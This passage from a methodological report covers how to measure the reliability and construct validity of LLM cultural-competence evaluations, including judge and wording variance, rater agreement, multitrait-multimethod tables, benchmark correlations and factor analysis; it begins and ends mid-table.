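| One wording, one judge, one run | 1 | 0.74 |
| One wording, one judge, five runs | 5 | 0.78 |
| Four wordings, one judge, one run | 4 | 0.84 |
| Two wordings, two judges, one run | 4 | 0.88 |
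| Four wordings, three judges, one run | 12 | 0.93 |

This formula is for ranking requests. If the level of the score matters, perhaps because there is a pass mark, the calculation also has to account for some judges and wordings being stricter overall, which lowers the reliability of a single rating to 0.67.

Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the method but don't measure the error in real tests. Messing (2026) made similar estimates from real tests in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In a safety test with 141 responses and three model judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5 percent. On MMLU, which has an answer key and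 needs no judge, about 80 percent of the variance came from the choice of questions.

Adding questions can't remove an error that comes from the judge. Messing showed this with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the average result for all the judges and wordings about 95 percent of the time. With one judge, one wording and 2,000 matches, it did so only 78 percent of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed the interval around one judge's opinion.

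The estimates also depend on which wordings count as equivalent. Messing excluded an MMLU prompt that did not ask for a letter answer, because many of the responses ran too long and were cut off. Marking those responses wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7 to 70 percent.

Rerunning the test a few times is still useful, because some models answer less consistently than others. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave nearly identical answers over ten runs, with alphas of at least 0.97, but GPT-5.4-mini had an alpha of only 0.60 on one of the two measures. Turning off random sampling hides this inconsistency, because a model that would say yes 55 percent of the time then says yes every time. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026)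 found that using this setting leads to misestimates of how closely models match human survey answers.

### A noise-to-signal ratio for value surveys

The Inglehart–Welzel Cultural Map places countries on two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. Researchers have placed language models on the map by giving them the same survey questions, and found them close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tests whether those positions are stable enough to interpret.

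They gave 12 models ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey, such as how important God is in the respondent's life and how justifiable abortion is. Each model answered under 30 system prompts, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person" or "a world citizen". Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question ten times under one neutral prompt with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. For each model and question, they then calculated

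noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation across seeds + standard deviation across prompts) ÷ standard deviation between the models' average answers.

A ratio above 1 is meant to show that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. Because of refusals, only 117 of the 120 model-question pairs had a usable ratio. The median was 0.87, but 49 pairs (42 percent) exceeded 1 and 14 exceeded 2. The highest ratio, 5.56, was for AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, on the question about abortion. Model size was a poor predictor of stability. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B never did.

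Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the neutral tone. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression side of the map under the neutral tone, so the broad finding about Western values held up. A claim that a particular model is closer to one country than to its neighbour would need much more precise scores.

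### How the formula affects the verdict

Suppose a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 across seeds and 0.9 across prompts, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.0. The ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) ÷ 1.0 = 1.2, so the question fails. But if the two kinds of noise are independent, they will sometimes cancel out, and the usual way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root:

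√(0.3² + 0.9²) ÷ 1.0 = 0.95.

The question now passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose simple addition because it gives an upper limit on the noise, and they argue that this makes a ratio above 1 strict evidence of a problem. In fact, it makes the evidence weaker, because the true ratio may be below 1 even when its upper limit is above 1. Using the square root with their published figures leaves about 37 pairs above 1 instead of 49. That is still nearly a third of the pairs, so the study's main warning still holds, but readers shouldn't take the exact count too seriously.

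The denominator is a bigger problem because it depends on which models are in the study. Suppose three models give average answers of 4, 5 and 6, so the standard deviation of those averages is 1.0. A model with noise of 1.2 then has a ratio of 1.2. If the researchers add a fourth model that averages 10, the standard deviation rises to 2.6 and that model's ratio falls from 1.2 to 0.46, though its answers haven't changed.

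The ratio also describes a single answer. Averaging 30 independent answers reduces random noise by a factor of more than five, so a pair with a ratio of 1.2 may still have a usable average. It doesn't help if all 30 prompts share a tone that pushes the answers in one direction.

A low ratio can hide instability too. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the median ratio for all the models was an acceptable 0.57. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same ratio, but its answer to the first prompt differed from its answers to 25 of the 29 others. Its answers varied by about a point on a ten-point scale, while the models' averages were further apart. The data are therefore good enough for comparing Claude with the other models, but not for quoting one of its answers as its opinion.

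### Refusals

A model that refuses a question under every prompt shows no variation, so a program that doesn't check for refusals would record it as perfectly stable. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B did the same for the question about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad rightly left these model-question pairs out of the ratio.

Partial refusals can distort a measure of stability. AceGPT-7B gave a usable answer about God under only 4 of the 30 prompts, and because those four answers matched, its standard deviation across prompts was zero. An evaluator should report the share of refusals next to every measure of stability and set a minimum number of answers, such as 20 of 30, for giving a score.

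Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also distort the result. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B often refused the survey's own wording. The median ratio for that question was 1.45, the highest of the ten, and it fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording.

They recommend leaving out any question with a ratio above 1 before interpreting a model's position. This would remove nine of the ten questions for Yi-6B and none for Qwen2.5-3B, so the two models would no longer be scored on the same questions. A better approach would be to keep the same questions for every model and show the uncertainty around each position.

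### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared noise with differences between countries, which do not depend on the models tested. They examined three assumptions behind tests of cultural alignment, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other leading models of the time.

**Stability** is the assumption that trivial changes to the test don't affect the results. Khan and colleagues asked models 180 opinion questions that had survey data from 15 countries, then reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

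They also had the models choose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Changing the model's role among hiring manager, job applicant and career coach also significantly changed them on three dimensions, though not the same three. These prompt changes are less trivial than reversing a list, because a manager and an applicant might reasonably want different things from a letter.

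Extrapolability is the assumption that a model's alignment on a few issues predicts its alignment on others. Khan and colleagues had models answer a 24-question values survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by the results. Groups based on one or two of the survey's six dimensions matched the groups based on all six little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem lies in generalizing from so few dimensions, not only in the models.

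**Steerability** is the assumption that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular country. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between people from different countries. An optimized prompt with examples reduced the ratio to 1.94. The comparison probably makes the models look slightly worse than they are, because national averages lie closer together than individual answers do.

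Khan and colleagues warned about forced choices. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others, but when Khan and colleagues offered a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Defenders of forced choices reply that indifferent people also have to pick something, and that a good statistical model will detect indifference in the resulting pattern.

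In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings estimated from some of a model's forced choices predicted 94.4 percent of its other choices, so the answers are far from random. But in *Mind the Gap* (2026), when 24 models could choose a neutral option while stating their preferences, they did so between 48 and 100 percent of the time. Forced choices seem to be consistent within their own format, but that doesn't mean the same preferences would appear in another format.

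The evidence on option order is also mixed. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, found that reversing the options changed the average score by only 0.03, although shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over several models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that the order and labels of the options still affected the values it measured. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) found that wording had a measurable effect, but a small one compared with that of the cultures the models were simulating. Since the size of the effect varies this much, an evaluator has to measure it for each new test.

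### Agreement between people

Perception-based indicators need human raters, who may agree partly by luck. Suppose two people judge a model's emails, and each of them calls 82 percent suitable. If they were marking at random at those rates, both would say "suitable" for about 67 percent of emails and "unsuitable" for about 3 percent, so they would agree on 70 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far they do better than that:

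kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

If they actually agree on 85 percent, kappa is (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, which means they achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

The same 85 percent agreement is more impressive when chance agreement is lower. In *The Culture Within*, people and a model judge agreed on 85.7 percent of labels for whether a response followed a documented norm. Both used the two labels about equally often, so chance would have produced only about 50 percent agreement, and kappa was 0.72. Evaluators should report raw agreement alongside kappa, because kappa can be low when nearly every response deserves the same mark, even if the raters rarely disagree.

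A low kappa doesn't show whether the raters made mistakes or hold different views. One way to find out is to give each rater some of the same responses again a few weeks later. Raters who contradict their own earlier marks are probably careless or working from a vague rule. If they repeat their marks, and people from the same community tend to agree, the raters probably do hold different views.

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that raters largely agreed within two cultural groups but not between them. Five American and five Chinese raters answered questions about 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among raters, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese raters. But the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12, and those ratings differed by an average of 1.77 points on a five-point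 scale. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many people in China. Lee and colleagues looked for images that would divide the groups, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary material.

A study that hired only the American raters would have had an excellent alpha and no sign of a problem. Its ratings would still have been a wrong measure of what suits Chinese users, because high agreement shows only that the raters share a standard. Averaging the two groups' ratings would hide the disagreement. The evaluator should recruit raters from each community that the score is meant to cover and report each group's results separately.

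Experts in the same profession also disagree. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, includes 60,896 physician judgements of whether a response met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variance in judgements, and the criterion being judged accounted for 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent depended on the case or was random. Most cases had only two raters and no repeat ratings, so the data can't separate momentary mistakes from considered differences of opinion.

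The odds that raters disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously phrased, but were no higher when the medical question itself was uncertain. Writing clearer probes may therefore remove some disagreement that better raters could not, though these categories explained only about 3 percent of the total variance.

### How reliable model judges are

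A common standard is that a model judge should agree with people as well as people agree with each other. HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, met this standard. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, agreement ranged from 55 to 75 percent both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

*MeditronFO* (2026) shows why this standard is too weak. The agreement between its judge, Gemma-4-31B, and HealthBench's physicians was 0.698, slightly above the physicians' own 0.672. But Gemma scored one model 6.9 points higher on the full test than OpenAI had using GPT-4.1, 11.6 points higher on the hard questions and 6.4 points lower on another subset. Two judges can both match physicians and still give a model quite different scores. A single judge may also make the same mistake every time, whereas individual physicians' mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of cases.

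For cultural judgements, agreement between model and human judges depends heavily on what is being judged. *CURE* (2025) compared a model judge with three trained annotators on 400 responses. Kappa was 0.79 for whether an answer was correct, close to the 0.82 among the annotators. In the Igbo study by Uzor and colleagues, kappa between the judge and the linguist was 0.83 for the quality of the language but below 0.12 for both epistemic fidelity and representational richness. The judge may have lacked the knowledge of Igbo customs needed to detect the errors, though the single linguist's strictness may again explain part of the gap.

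For pragmatic proficiency, the judge ranked the responses much as the linguist did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but scored them 0.79 points higher on a two-point scale, so kappa was only 0.26. Such a judge could help to compare models but not to decide whether any of them is good enough.

*JuICE* (2026) tested judges on longer texts. 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh helped mark errors in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice. For example, a Bangladeshi reader might object to a character visiting a coffee shop where a roadside tea stall would be natural. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of only 0.51. The six strongest judges found 38 to 69 percent of factual errors about a culture but only 19 to 31 percent of cases where a response left out essential cultural context. The reference list kept only errors that all the human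 validators accepted, so some of the judges' apparent false alarms may have been real errors.

Judges can also favour one community by accident because of how they use the rating scale. The six judges in Lee and colleagues' study rarely gave the two lowest marks. Where the American raters disliked an image and the Chinese raters did not, the judges' scores were closer to those of the Chinese raters. Asking the judges to adopt an American perspective reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

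Using several judges won't correct a bias that they share. Kishore made all three simulated judges reward long answers, yet their combined scores still had a correlation of 0.88 with human scores and passed every usual check of agreement. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared answer length with the gap between the judges' scores and the human scores. Agreement can also depend on the language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a 2025 study of five judges in 25 languages, in which the average kappa was about 0.3 and agreement was even lower in languages with little training data.

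### A reliability plan

Starting with a small pilot takes the least work. For one indicator, the evaluator could take 30 questions and write four equivalent wordings of each. Two people who know the subject should then confirm that the four wordings mean the same thing. Running every wording three times gives 360 responses per model, and if three judges score each response once, the pilot needs 1,080 judgements per model. At least three people from each community should also score about 100 of the responses, and score 20 of them again later.

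The pilot shows where to spend the rest of the budget. In Messing's safety test, using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Going up to five wordings and eight runs cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost. If a pilot gives similar results, the evaluator should run each wording once and spend the savings on more questions or human raters.

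| Pilot result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Answers change between identical runs | Average several runs and report how often the model gives each answer |
| One wording gives very different scores from the others | Check whether it asks something different, and remove it if it does |
| Every wording gives a different score | Rewrite the questions and run a new pilot |
| A second set of questions gives a different score | Add questions, or narrow the claim to the topics tested |
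| Raters contradict their own earlier marks | Rewrite the scoring rule |
| Raters divide by community | Keep the indicator and report a score for each community |
| Judges agree with each other but not with people | Use human raters for this indicator |
| The model often refuses | Report refusals separately, and give no score if too few answers remain |

The amount of instability an evaluator can accept depends on the claim. Suppose an evaluator wants to claim that one model adapts messages to the reader better than another. The first model leads by 8, 1 and 9 points under three wordings but trails by 2 points under a fourth. Its average lead is 4 points, but the evaluator can't safely make the claim, because a different choice of wording could have reversed the result. The same indicator would be stable enough to show that both models are 30 points behind a third.

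If the results are still too unstable after two rewrites, the evaluator should drop the indicator. If it belonged to a formative set and no other indicator covers the same aspect, the evaluator has to report that aspect as unmeasured. A smaller version of the pilot is also worth running whenever a developer updates the judge, because a change in scores caused by the update might otherwise look like a change in the models.

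## Testing whether indicators measure the parts they are assigned to

An indicator can pass every reliability check and still measure the wrong part. For example, a scoping test might rank models the same way under every wording and every judge because it measures how well they read long questions, not how well they scope. Evaluators can check for this problem by correlating indicators across models. Scores for the same part should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores for other parts (discriminant validity).

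Two tests may also agree just because they are built alike. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) therefore proposes measuring each of several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

### The table of traits and methods

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether scoping and pragmatic proficiency are separate parts. Each part gets a multiple-choice test and a free-text test scored by a model judge. For scoping, the model either picks the city whose customs apply or advises a user about tipping in Shinjuku. For proficiency, it either picks the most suitable of four phrases or writes a whole email. The evaluator gives all four tests to the same models and gets these invented results:

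| | Scoping, choice | Scoping, text | Proficiency, choice | Proficiency, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping, choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Scoping, text | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Proficiency, choice | 0.40 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Proficiency, text | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. They replace each score's correlation with itself, which would always be 1, as Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains.

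These results support the division. Two tests of the same part in different formats correlate at 0.70, while two tests of different parts in the same format correlate at only 0.40. If general ability, the part, the format and random error contribute independently to a score, the evaluator can estimate each one's share of the variance in scores. Tests that share neither a part nor a format correlate at 0.25, which is general ability's share. The part's share is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, the format's share is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, and the remaining 0.15 is random error.

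Here is the same calculation for two less welcome patterns.

| | Division supported | Format effect | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same part, different formats | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Different parts, same format | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Different parts, different formats | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Share due to the part | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Share due to the format | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

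When there is a format effect, the scores mostly show how well a model handles multiple choice or satisfies the judge. An evaluator who built only the free-text tests would see a correlation of 0.75 and might conclude that scoping and proficiency are the same thing. An evaluator who tested scoping by multiple choice and proficiency by free text would see a correlation of 0.20 and think they were clearly separate. Neither could discover the mistake without the other two tests.

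In the last column, scores for the same part agree very well across the two formats, but scores for different parts agree just as well when they share a format. The evaluator therefore has no evidence that the tests measure two different things. An evaluator who checked only convergence would miss this problem.

Unreliable scores can hide all of these patterns. The correlation between two scores can't normally exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 will correlate at no more than about 0.5 even if they measure the same ability.

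Psychologists have since developed more elaborate statistical versions of the table. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these are often hard to fit and that researchers don't agree on which version to use, so the plain table is still a sensible starting point. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a table for language models whose methods are a direct question, a paraphrase, a translation and an assigned persona. This table would show how much a score depends on the prompt, but not how much it depends on the answer format or the judge.

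### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to published benchmarks. Nobody designed these benchmarks to fill a table of traits and methods, and few have been validated, so the researchers had no trusted test to compare the others with. Instead, they grouped benchmarks with similar aims under a shared label and compared whole groups. They sorted 17 capability benchmarks under four labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety benchmarks under seven, such as bias and refusal. They then ran 53 models on up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark.

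They then removed eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored hardly better than the median one, so the rankings meant little. On the other four, the rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format. For example, bAbI's instructions called for a single-word answer, but 52 of its questions needed two words, such as "west north" for a route, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

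For the remaining 48, Desai and colleagues compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models, using Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

If one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. Ranks suit this purpose because 60 percent on one benchmark can't be compared directly with 60 percent on another.

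Rankings discard the individual answers, so the researchers added a second test for the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. For every pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gave each language model a single ability, or latent trait, for both benchmarks, and another that gave it a separate ability for each. Both used the equation that Dhar and colleagues applied to translated questions, in which the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty.

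The researchers hid 20 percent of the answers and used each statistical model to predict them. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The result for a pair is

gain = AUC with two abilities − AUC with one ability.

A gain near zero means that one ability predicts the answers about as well as two.

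| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from a second ability |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

### Which labels held up

Except for summarization, benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly as those with the same label. Consistent with this, including a second ability improved predictions slightly less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. A developer who reports separate "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores from such tests may be reporting two measurements of nearly the same thing.

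Many of the safety labels had the opposite problem. Correlations between benchmarks that shared a safety label were on average 0.29 lower than between those that shared a capability label, and for refusal, safety detection and bias they were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other kinds of safety benchmark, but the difference averaged only 0.04, which is weak evidence that these tests measure capability instead of safety.

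Refusal and over-refusal provided the clearest support for separate labels. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other (average correlation −0.42), and including a second ability in the analysis helped most for this pair.

The two labels record different failures, but they may not reflect two independent traits. A model that refuses nearly everything would do well on refusal tests and badly on over-refusal tests, so a single trait, strictness, could produce much of the pattern. A statistical model with only one ability can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour to avoid this problem, but don't report doing so for over-refusal, so the gain of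 0.062 may overstate the need for two abilities. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models, an over-refusal benchmark falls in the same cluster as the refusal tests, with its sign reversed. Users still need both scores, because a model can do well on both despite the correlation of −0.42.

### The effect of format

Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks correlate because of what they measure or how they measure it. Across pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they regressed each pair's correlation on whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free text checked against a stored answer, and free text scored by a model judge. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for sharing a label.

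When they reduced format to whether a model judge did the scoring, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label's fell to −0.058. But this second regression can hardly separate the effect of the judge from the effect of measuring refusal, because all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a model judge and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, did group with other multiple-choice tests, but it is only one case.

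Better evidence comes from the bias benchmarks, several of which give separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, correlations between scores for different groups on the same benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

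Individual benchmarks can also be assigned to the wrong capability. BBQ, a bias benchmark, asks questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also just reason poorly. Ignoring signs, the average correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks. The bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with each other that almost any test might look out of place among them, but the content of BBQ's questions makes it plausible that accuracy on them depends on reasoning. This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

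DecodingTrust-Fair has a similar problem. It gives models details such as a person's age, education, race and gender, asks them to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000, and penalizes differences in the predictions between groups. Models that ranked higher on knowledge benchmarks tended to rank lower on DecodingTrust-Fair, and this correlation was stronger than the one between its rankings and those of bias benchmarks. A model with more knowledge of real income inequalities may reproduce them in its predictions and score lower as a result.

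### Reservations about the comparison

Desai and colleagues repeated the main analyses on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight of the nine main results held in both groups, and the ninth was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Replacing the default judge on four benchmarks changed none of the conclusions.

Three other doubts about the comparison are harder to resolve. Benchmark builders often define their aims vaguely, which makes the labels broad, so two "bias" benchmarks may correlate weakly because each measures a different thing well. The comparison also doesn't adjust for general ability, which could make reasoning and knowledge look alike even if they are distinct. And some constructs, like the Apgar score, are formative, so their indicators need not correlate. A weak correlation between benchmarks under a safety label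 is therefore a reason to examine them, but it doesn't prove they are bad.

For a formative part such as representational richness, the evaluator should check that different tests of the same indicator agree. For example, a multiple-choice test and a free-text test of stereotype avoidance should agree, because both are meant to measure the same thing.

### Factor analysis

With many scores, a table of correlations becomes too large to read. Factor analysis summarizes it by looking for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced the correlations:

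score on a task = (loading₁ × factor₁) + (loading₂ × factor₂) + … + error.

A loading shows how strongly a factor affects scores on a task. If two tasks share only one factor, with standardized loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. In exploratory factor analysis, software estimates all the loadings, and a researcher names each factor by looking at the tasks with the highest loadings on it. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which tasks belong to which factor and tests whether the data fit that assignment.

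Researchers often choose the number of factors with parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than those found in random data of the same size.

Factor analysis of language models' benchmark scores usually yields one very large factor, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on most others. That factor could reflect general ability or model size. In a sample that mixes small and large models, differences in size alone would make scoping and pragmatic proficiency correlate.

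### The structured capabilities model

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate model size from capability, using data from 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking items that people swap. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Size therefore explains some, but not most, of the agreement between tasks.

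An ordinary factor analysis of these scores gave one factor that accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. Model size, on a logarithmic scale, explained 47 percent of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. It lets size influence each capability directly:

capability = weight × log(size) + everything else.

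It also transforms the scores, because accuracy can't rise in a straight line for ever. Apart from a scaling factor, the transformed score is

log((accuracy − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − accuracy)).

On a task with two options, the guessing rate is 0.5. An improvement from 75 to 80 percent then counts as 0.41, while one from 90 to 95 percent counts as 0.81, because gains are harder near 100 percent.

With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. Kearns describes the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as tasks that need intuition about meaning, such as sarcasm, and the third as puzzles with many steps. Kearns concludes that the single large factor was a proxy for size.

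The results support a weaker conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent. The transformation alone had therefore already split the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed the split. Size still explained 38 to 55 percent of the differences on each of the three factors in the full model. Adding size improved two criteria that balance fit against complexity but slightly worsened the measures of fit alone.

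Kearns then tested whether the capabilities could predict performance on a task that the analysis had not used. The main comparison was with observational scaling laws, a method by Ruan and colleagues that condenses benchmark scores into a few components without allowing for measurement error.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error on the held-out scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
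| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than its rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between their averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70 percent of that difference came from a single task, which involved working out when events happened. Both did far better than size alone, which is a reason not to treat capability scores as stand-ins for size.

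Kearns acknowledges that the analysis is exploratory, can't establish causes, and uses contrived puzzles but no safety tasks. Every task was also multiple choice, so a factor in these data could partly reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions, and no analysis of the same data could reveal this.

### One factor or several

Other researchers have found one factor sufficient. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor explained 90 percent of the variance, but the analysis covered only 19 models and five benchmarks.

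Even when one factor explains most of the variance, the rest may not be noise. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a factor that explains almost 70 percent of the variance, yet parallel analysis of the same data supported up to three factors. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, concluded that a single general factor lies behind two versions of a public leaderboard. But on the first version, with 3,792 models, the plain one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.304. RMSEA measures misfit, and researchers usually want it below 0.08. Some pairs of benchmarks also had links that the general factor couldn't explain. MMLU and a set of mathematics problems were one such pair, probably because MMLU also contains mathematics.

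Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size. The factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, did not rise steadily with size, but it rose sharply in models tuned to follow instructions. This is good evidence that the IFEval factor reflects an ability distinct from the general one, because instruction tuning changes it separately.

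The benchmark labels explained only part of what remained. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so a good fit alone doesn't prove that the labels are right.

The number of factors depends heavily on which indicators the analysis includes. Ten broad capability tests may well yield one factor, but *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that three were needed for its eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variance in those benchmarks and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. An analysis with one indicator of scoping and nine of knowledge is unlikely to produce a scoping factor, even if scoping is a separate ability.

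A factor can be real even if it correlates with model size, just as reading ability is distinct from age even though children's reading scores rise with age. For an evaluator of cultural competence, it is useful to check whether two indicators of scoping still agree more with each other than with other indicators after controlling for general ability.

### Running the test on cultural indicators

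No published study appears to have tested indicators of cultural competence in this way. The closest work is the audit of NormAd-ETI, which separated two judgements within one benchmark. Singh and colleagues note that the other main cultural benchmarks also reduce cultural judgement to a single score or label, which leaves no parts to compare. Desai and colleagues used no cultural labels in their study. They dropped two tests of values, CIVICS and WorldValuesBench, because the models' scores were too close together. They also left out benchmarks that needed human raters, non-Latin scripts or more than one turn.

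Their released scores still let a developer check whether a new scoping test measures something distinct from reasoning, knowledge and refusal. The developer can run the test on models from the released set and correlate the results with the existing scores for those abilities. This avoids repeating the original data collection, which took about 1,050 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or roughly 19 hours per benchmark. If the scoping test correlates at 0.9 with a mathematics benchmark, it probably isn't isolating scoping. Checking convergence requires a second test of scoping in a different format, which the developer will have to build.

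The nomological network for each part supplies the expected correlations. Before comparing them with the results, the developer should remove general ability. If two scores correlate at *r*, and their correlations with a general score are *a* and *b*, the correlation that remains is

(*r* − *a* × *b*) ÷ √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − *b*²)).

If every cultural test correlates at 0.8 with the general score, two scoping tests that correlate at 0.80 with each other still correlate at 0.16 ÷ 0.36, or 0.44, after the adjustment. For a scoping test and a proficiency test that correlate at 0.70, the adjusted correlation is 0.06 ÷ 0.36, or 0.17. This wider gap gives some support to the division between scoping and proficiency. The general score should come from tests with little cultural content, such as mathematics, or the adjustment will remove some of what the developer wants to measure. The adjustment doesn't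 require knowing a model's size, so it also works for commercial models, whose size is often secret.

The number of models limits how much anyone can read into these figures. For a true correlation of 0.5, the observed value will usually fall in these ranges:

| Independent models | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|
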